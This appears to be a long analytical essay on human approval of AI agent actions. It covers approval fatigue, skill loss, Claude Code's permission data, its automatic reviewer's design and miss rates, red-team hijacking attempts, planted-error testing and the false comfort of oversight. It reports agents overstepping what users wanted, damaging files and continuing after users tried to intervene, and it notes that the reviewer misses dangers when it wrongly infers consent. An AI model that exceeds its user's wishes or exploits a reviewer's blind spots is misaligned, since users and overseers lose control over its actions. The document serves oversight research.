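Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Industrial plants tried to force operators to pay attention by having them keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers who are required to click "approve" can likewise do so without thinking.

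Attention seems to decline in real work too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews, and people whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

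However, the agents' code may have improved, since their makers updated them during those months. Reviewers who have learned that an agent is reliable will reasonably check it less, and in this data that would look much like fatigue. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to tell the two apart.

Evidence from medicine suggests that designers may be able to reduce fatigue by showing fewer alerts and repeating them less. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians whose software reminded them about things like overdue vaccines. Fatigue here meant ignoring the software rather than agreeing with it. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them repeated earlier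 ones about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and six newly introduced reminders did not become less effective over time.

The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may have contributed to the results. But if the results carry over to approvals, two things a designer controls, the number of requests and the share that are repeats, matter more than how long the system has been running.

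### How supervisors lose their skills

Lost skill is harder to recover from than fatigue, which wears off after a rest. Bainbridge described the irony that operators get less practice as a system does more. This matters most in an emergency. Emergencies tend to need unusual actions, so the person who steps in should be more skilled than average, yet a former operator who has only been watching may have become inexperienced.

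Such a person also doesn't know the current situation. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An employee who opens one refund request after a morning of other work has had no such preparation, and may not know that the same warehouse has been sending out broken zips all week.

Automation can appear safe for years because its first supervisors used to do the job themselves. Bainbridge warned that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their supervisors get the least practice. Any organization that reduces approval fatigue by sending its employees fewer requests faces the same problem, since they will have more attention for each request but less experience to judge it with.

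Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make both problems worse, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can follow, and its user has to supervise it while trying to get something else done. As the agent takes over more of the work, the user has fewer occasions to look for evidence, question an answer or consider alternatives, all habits that supervision depends on.

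They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose the company that makes the shop's agent counts each approved refund as a success and trains on those records. Tired employees approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training favours such summaries, which make it even easier to approve without checking. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the records don't show whether the employee read the request.

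The evidence for these claims is uneven. Studies from several fields support the claim that people miss problems when they supervise reliable automation. The claim that using AI erodes critical thinking relies partly on early research, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Writing essays is very different from approving payments. Mitchell and colleagues predict the feedback loop but haven't tested it.

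They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan that is still unfolding. This shows that supervising an agent is harder than evaluating search results, but not that people can't learn to do it. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt.

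### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published data on how people respond to permission requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but refused 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Neither figure by itself shows that people are careless. If 97% of the actions were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, and the company acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. People may refuse a plan because they want the work done differently, not because it is dangerous. The contrast does show that users are willing to refuse a request when it covers the whole task and they have an opinion about it.

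Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice danger. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then tested its automatic reviewer on the same commands.

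The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic reviewer blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often they agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the automatic reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), only six more than the reviewer alone. If the testers had spotted the commands that the reviewer missed as often as they spotted the rest, they would have refused about 17 of those 116 instead of six. The commands that the reviewer missed may have looked more harmless to people too.

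Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although people who reached 50 requests may also have been faster, less careful workers from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session. A team that only cut the number of requests might catch 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%, but would still miss most of them.

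Some of the rest may come from requests that people can't interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and attributes the damage in 31 of them to approval requests that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

The trial has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

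This comparison also doesn't report how often safe commands were wrongly blocked. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that automatic review was better than constant confirmation, but he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence that it resists attacks.

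### Users who turn off the requests

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Many evidently found the interruptions worse than the risk, which suggests that being asked did not make them comfortable.

They may still have had worries about the agent. Some were probably working in isolated environments where it could do little harm, and heavy users account for more of the sessions, but others may have been uneasy and in a hurry. Two practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* took opposite approaches, and both were uncomfortable. One bypassed requests and described "just cross[ing] my fingers", while the other read and approved each request by hand and called it exhausting.

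Hospital staff have responded to alarms in a similar way. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, reports that some hospitals intentionally disabled or avoided alarms because of unsustainable fatigue among nurses. People who switch off a warning also lose it in the rare case when it matters. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, users had set the agent to approve its actions automatically. The reports don't include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so we can't tell from them how risky automatic approval is.

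Some people do want to be asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred a request each time. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers for Anthropic's website, and they were enthusiastic about automatic review. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health said that employees saw it as "a weight off their shoulders", but he had set it not to approve Slack messages or emails because he disliked having an agent contact people for him. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro used automatic review for all his coding but checked the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they went out.

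Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their accounts are weak evidence of how common such feelings are. But they agree with the students who were upset when OpenClaw emailed a professor without asking. Users seem to value being asked most when another person will see the result. If a system also asks about every file edit, the user may run out of patience before it asks about an email.

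Bainbridge suggested that people also take comfort in knowing they could take over competently. For someone without that skill, supervising a machine is "very boring but very responsible". An employee who still knows how to judge a refund may therefore approve one more calmly than an employee who has to trust the agent.

### Fewer requests, firmer limits and isolation

The easiest way to reduce approvals is to stop asking people questions that software can answer, such as whether a refund exceeds the order price. Related actions can also be grouped. If a task involves refunding a coat, emailing the customer and correcting the stock count, the employee can approve all three in one request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review because it lets people evaluate related actions together.

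The more important a remaining request is, the more it should stand out. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% with requests they didn't expect. Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of drug-safety software, found only single-site studies of this approach.

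Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't guarantee that they will check each one more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the ten actions that an automatic reviewer passed to them approved slightly more of the unrequested ones than people who decided on all 18. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, so fatigue had little time to develop.

A standing limit needs no attention once someone has set it, but people who are tired of approval requests tend to write permissions instead of limits. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In the shop, an employee tired of small refunds might tell the software to approve everything for returning customers, including a mistaken $4,000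 refund.

Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one particular recipient. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference. So the shop can have a manager confirm any new rule at a quiet time, after looking at the cases it would have covered, instead of asking an employee who is busy clearing a queue.

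Isolation limits the damage a bad approval can do. An agent that works on a copy of the shop's order records can delete all of them without harming the business, so nobody needs to approve each change. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the user's machine breaks the isolation. A refund has to reach the customer's bank, so isolation can protect the work before the payment but not the payment itself.

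None of these remedies keeps the approver's skills from fading. Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shared shifts for long or high-stakes work.

### Automatic reviewers that fall back to a person

In Claude Code, fixed rules let through two kinds of action without review: actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. An automatic reviewer checks other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, before they take effect.

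The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Its designers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to allow something dangerous. Human approvers rarely have that protection, and in the coin-flip trial the agent's arguments swayed most of the analysts' decisions.

It first runs a quick check that flags any action that might be dangerous, then a slower check that reasons about the flagged actions. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in a separate set of 52 real cases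 where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In the shop, a reviewer might similarly mistake a manager's instruction to "sort this customer out" for permission to pay a refund.

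When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user, or stops if no user is present. A person is therefore in the loop only for the few actions that reach them, and at most on the loop for the rest, if they are watching.

This arrangement could make the approver's job much more rewarding. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer blocks 89% of the wrong ones and 0.4% of the good ones. If the shop sent every blocked refund to an employee, the employee would see about 13 requests, nine of them wrong. Someone who finds a real problem in two out of three requests has a good reason to read them. The reviewer would still miss about one wrong refund, which the employee would never see. The two rates come from separate tests on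 coding commands, so the shop would have to measure its own.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each one for harm and for whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

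Outside testers have also tried to defeat the reviewer. After Anthropic strengthened it using findings from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with automatic review through material the models read, and none succeeded. The models themselves seem to account for most of this resistance, because only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without a reviewer.

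### More freedom as a record builds up

Experienced users already give agents more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

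One explanation is that people learn to step in when something looks wrong instead of approving every step, which moves them from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". This would fit *Let the Agent Do It?*, where 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped their agents. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

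A high approval rate is poor evidence that the shop's agent has a good record, because it may reflect the approver more than the agent. If 5% of refunds are wrong and a tired employee catches 13.6% of those, the employee will refuse fewer than one refund in 100. Judged by its approvals, the agent would look more than 99% accurate when it is really 95% accurate.

A better record comes from a random sample that someone checks carefully, without a queue waiting. If 600 sampled refunds contain no mistakes, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%. Under the expected-cost rule, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would justify raising the approval limit from $137 to about $275. The shop should lower the limit again if mistakes start to appear in the sample, and start a new record when the agent's maker replaces the underlying model.

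A record also applies only to the kind of work that produced it. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers. The company had tested automatic review internally and with outside attackers before making it the default in Claude Code, and says it used those findings to strengthen the feature across its products. But its published data, including the trial with 1,053 testers, is specifically about Claude Code.

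Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can reverse many of a coding agent's mistakes, but people who use an agent for email or bookings often can't undo its mistakes. They may also be less able to recognise a dangerous action, which would make their approval a weaker safeguard and a good automatic reviewer more valuable. The reviewer would need separate testing on emails and bookings to measure how often it stops harmful ones and how often it blocks good ones.

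## Testing whether people are both reassured and protected

A team testing an automatic reviewer only needs to measure how well it separates bad actions from good ones. With a human approver, the team also needs to measure whether people feel more comfortable, because they could be reassured, protected, both or neither. The designs in this table are likely examples of these four results, though measurements might prove some of them wrong.

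| Result | A typical design | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reassured and protected | An agent drafts a short email and sends nothing until the user clicks "send" | The user can judge the message and knows it can't go out early |
| Reassured but not protected | A doctor signs an AI system's treatment plans but can't change them | Patients trust the signature, but the plans stay the same |
| Protected but uneasy | An employee has to decide on a refund before seeing the agent's proposal | The employee relies less on the agent but dislikes the extra work |
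| Neither | An employee has to approve 400 refunds in a morning | The employee is worn out and catches little |

The last result also covers people who try to stop an agent and fail. In 17 of the 42 cases that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* draws on, the agent could carry on after its user tried to intervene.

The doctor example comes from *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind about an imaginary hospital tool called DocBot. It reports strong evidence that people are more willing to adopt AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks. If that is right, designs that reassure people without protecting them may be common. But much of this evidence comes from people imagining AI in medicine or the courts, and the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues found no effect of human oversight on how fair people thought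 a decision was.

Each result needs a different remedy. A shop owner who is protected but uneasy may only need to hear about an existing spending limit. An owner who is reassured but not protected needs a better check, and may feel worse after learning how little the old one protected them.

### Measuring comfort

Psychologists have validated questionnaires about AI anxiety, but these cover much more than anxiety about what one agent might do next. In the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019, people rate 21 statements from 1 to 7. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, eight statements are about learning and using AI, six about losing jobs to it, four about wider social risks and three about humanlike machines. A sample statement in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* is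 "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious".

The four statements about wider risks come closest to addressing unpredictability. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of cancer nurses, describes them as covering misconceptions about AI's autonomy and malfunctions. Even if an approval point lowered each of a person's four ratings by one, their total would fall by only 4 on a scale from 21 to 147.

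Other scales have different limits. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) measures how threatening people find four types of AI function in a particular field. Its developers tested it on 891 people, covering loans, recruitment and medical treatment. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) presents a 13-item prototype with a section on the stress of interacting with AI, which is closer to what a designer needs. But its developers built it with simulated data and had yet to validate it conventionally.

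A general measure of momentary anxiety would suit an approval point better. *The talking heads attentional bias assessment task* describes one, Marteau and Bekker's short form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which has three statements about feeling tense and three about feeling calm. In *Brains over beauty*, people rated how much each statement applied to them "right now", from 1 to 4, before and after an experiment. The researchers reversed the scores for the calm statements and averaged all six. The short form detects changes about as well as the full 20-item version.

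The shop should ask these questions while the agent is working and the outcome is still unknown, because stress in the snake game rose with uncertainty about what would happen next. The scale measures how tense people are but not why, so the shop should add a question such as "How worried are you about what the agent will do next?" Pochampally and colleagues also wrote their own questions, because they found no existing questionnaire about wanting to approve an individual action.

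Surveys should ask about fear and annoyance separately. Iqbal asked the professionals who took a data-science hiring test how "irritated, stressed, or frustrated" they had felt. An approval point could make someone less afraid of the agent but more irritated by interruptions, and their answer to a combined question like this one might not change.

Willingness to delegate is another useful measure. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a task people would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. That wording leaves out doubts about the system's ability, which are part of why an unpredictable agent makes people uncomfortable. The shop could instead give its employees a real choice each evening between handing the next day's refunds to the agent and doing them by hand.

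Repeated checking can be a sign of worry. An owner who opens an unchanged list of refunds six times on a Sunday is probably not at ease, and repeatedly looking at refunds that have already arrived also suggests anxiety. But checking can also be good supervision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people ask for more information as the stakes rise. If an employee looks longer at a $2,000 refund than at a $20 one, that suggests care.

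People who turn approvals off may feel reassured, or they may just be tired of being asked. Anthropic says that the company Gusto adopted automatic review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The software could ask people why they are changing the setting, since an employer might otherwise mistake exasperated employees for reassured ones.

### Planting harmless errors

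To measure protection, the shop has to know which requests are wrong, which it can do by planting errors itself. For example, the software could show an employee a proposed refund of $900 beside a real order for $90. Whichever button the employee clicks, no money moves, and the software sends the correct request to a colleague so the customer doesn't have to wait. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that an organisation respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining.

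The shop should record four things:

- the employee's catch rate on the planted errors
- the share of good refunds that the employee wrongly refuses
- the time each decision takes
- how all of these change between the start and end of a session

The catch rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both for a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors two points from the right answer, but 55% of those four points away. A shop that tested its employees only with $4,000 refunds on $400 orders would therefore probably overestimate how many $450 refunds on those orders they would catch.

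Decision times can show that someone didn't read a request, but not that they did. Nobody can compare an order, a photo and a returns policy in three seconds. Someone who takes a minute may have read carefully or may have been away from their desk. Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking for people whose reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, and for people who take no longer over complicated requests than over simple ones.

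The shop should plant errors at random points in a session to see whether attention fades. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, and testing them only at the start of a session would not have shown this decline.

Planting errors also makes bad requests more common. If 1% of the shop's 40 daily requests are wrong and it plants two more each day, employees see about six times as many bad requests. They may then pay more attention than usual, so their normal catch rate could be lower than the measured one.

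Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Employees may also adapt to the test, for example by refusing anything unusual to avoid missing a planted error. The shop should tell employees that it plants errors but not when, and should use the results to improve the screen and the workload rather than to rank employees.

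### Why the approval rate proves nothing

Approval rates are much easier to collect than catch rates, but they can't replace them. Suppose three employees each review 1,000 refunds, 30 of them wrong:

| Employee | Wrong refunds refused | Good refunds refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses at random | 1 | 29 | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses only good refunds | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

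All three approve 97% of requests, the same share as Claude Code's users. A lower rate wouldn't prove that they were careful either, because an employee who refused half the refunds by flipping a coin would catch only about half the wrong ones.

### How much 100 planted errors can show

Suppose the shop plants 100 errors and its employees catch 14. The catch rate is 14%, but another 100 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard method, the Wilson interval, estimates the range of catch rates that fit the result. If *s* is the share caught, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

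(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *s* at 0.14 and *n* at 100, the interval runs from roughly 9% to 22%. This rules out the 80% the shop might have hoped for, but is less useful for deciding which refunds need approval. The earlier figures were a $50 loss, a $1 check and 2% of good refunds wrongly refused at $5 each. With these figures, under the expected-cost rule, asking an employee pays off above an error rate of about 10% if the true catch rate is 22%, but only above about 24% if it is 9%.

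The catch rate in the trial with 1,053 testers was almost the same, but its interval is only about 12% to 16% because the sample was ten times larger. Each of those testers also saw just one dangerous command. If the shop's 100 errors all went to the same four employees, the results would depend heavily on those four, and the formula would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

Comparing two approval screens takes more data. If employees caught 14 of 100 errors with the old screen and 24 of 100 with a new one, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −1 to 21 percentage points, so the new screen might be no better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point improvement, the shop would need to plant about 240 errors with each screen. At two a day, planting all 480 would take nearly a year of working days. A company that sells the software to hundreds of shops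 could plant that many in a week.

### A trial of approval, undo and notice

No experiment described so far compares the main ways of giving people control and measures both anxiety and protection. A company that makes an agent for small businesses could run one by randomly assigning their owners to three groups:

- **Prior approval.** The agent waits for the owner before each change.
- **Undo.** The agent makes the change at once, and the owner can reverse it with one click for 24 hours.
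- **Notice only.** The agent makes the change and tells the owner, who has to correct any mistake by hand.

The notice group separates the effect of being informed from the effect of having control. If its members were as calm as the others, that would suggest people mainly want to know what the agent is doing. If the undo group were as calm as the approval group, the company could avoid many interruptions.

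The trial should use only changes that someone can fully reverse, such as corrections to stock counts, because a sent email can't really be undone. This makes the comparison fair, but the results might not apply to emails or refunds. All three groups should have the same spending limits and a button that stops the agent.

The main measure of protection could be the share of planted errors still in place after 24 hours. It works for all three groups, whether owners refuse a change, undo it or correct it by hand. The researchers should also count the good changes that owners refuse or reverse, and record the time they spend. The planted errors should affect only a copy of the stock records, so that a missed one can't disrupt the business.

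To measure comfort, the researchers could ask owners the six anxiety questions before the trial, on the first day, and in weeks one, two, four and eight. Finding an error could make an owner more anxious, so the researchers should plant errors for only half of each group and use the other half to compare comfort between groups. If those other halves contained about 230 owners each, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups, after correcting for three comparisons. The trial would therefore need about 1,400 owners, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

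First reactions may not last. An approval button might calm people in the first week, when they fear the agent, and irritate them by the eighth, when they have approved hundreds of harmless changes. Undo might become more reassuring over time if owners are nervous until they have used it once and seen it work.

Usage records can't settle whether people are both reassured and protected. The Decoder suggests several reasons for a steady rise in Claude Code's autonomy, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. A trial could keep the agent's version fixed and give every group similar work. It would also have to keep surveying owners who stop using the agent. If the most anxious people in the notice group left in week two, the group would appear calmer even if nobody in it had been reassured.

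### Telling people they are in control

A company that finds its approval requests reassure people without protecting them has to decide what to tell its users. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes the announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, in which OpenAI told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission and they can interrupt it. Passi and Singh, who studied how people oversee agents in a computational biology laboratory, argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, have real control over it and can act in time. A pause button doesn't help people understand what the system can do or see what it is doing.

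The shop's statement that "a person approves every large refund" can be true and still mislead customers, who will probably imagine someone reading the complaint. If the shop knows that its employees catch 14% of planted errors, it knows this picture is wrong. It could instead say that an employee can refuse a refund and that customers can ask for a second decision, as long as both are true.

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policies and argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. He concludes that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms. He argues that they also let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

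Green and a co-author criticise presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to AI harm, in an opinion article quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The plan would then need democratic review and approval by the public before the agency could adopt it. A shop doesn't need a public vote on refunds, but it could test its approvers before relying on them.

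### Blaming the person who clicked

False reassurance can also harm the approver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

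In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled Volvo's built-in safety features, which might have stopped the car. The safety driver had been looking down before the crash, so she may have shared some of the fault. But before the investigators reported their findings, the local police chief had said that Uber was probably not to blame and that the driver could be charged.

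Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands too quickly, and people blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain.

An approver is in a weaker position than those technicians. The shop can identify the employee from the approval record within minutes of a bad refund, and because the request was on the screen, the employee appears to have known what they were approving. The record should include what the screen showed, how many requests the employee had already handled and how long the shop allowed for each.

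Planted errors can also help determine who is responsible when an employee misses a real error. If employees in general miss 86 of 100 planted errors, that is strong evidence that an employee who missed a similar real one was not unusually careless. The shop chose to rely on a check it knew would usually fail, so it bears most of the responsibility. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and have someone independent review any failures.

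### When weak control might still help

Human oversight that reassures people without protecting them can still be worth having, because it may persuade them to use a more accurate system. In In-Mind's invented example, DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80%. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients refuse DocBot and see a doctor instead unless a doctor signs DocBot's diagnosis. Without the signature, 850 patients get a correct diagnosis. If the signature persuades everyone to accept DocBot, 900 do, even if the doctor never reads anything. Leaving out the signature because it is misleading would give 50 more patients the wrong diagnosis.

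But an empty signature would be just as effective at persuading patients to use a bad product. If DocBot were right only 70% of the time, persuading everyone to use it would reduce correct diagnoses from 750 to 700. The signature doesn't help patients tell the good version from the bad one, so the argument depends on separate evidence that DocBot is better than doctors. A hospital with that evidence could show it to patients.

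A company can offer people weak control without deceiving them. Dietvorst's participants knew they could move the model's forecasts by only two percentiles, yet many more of them chose to use it than did participants who couldn't change the forecasts at all. The company can tell people what their control can't prevent, and use spending limits or other safeguards for the rest. It should also accept the blame for failures that the control couldn't have prevented.
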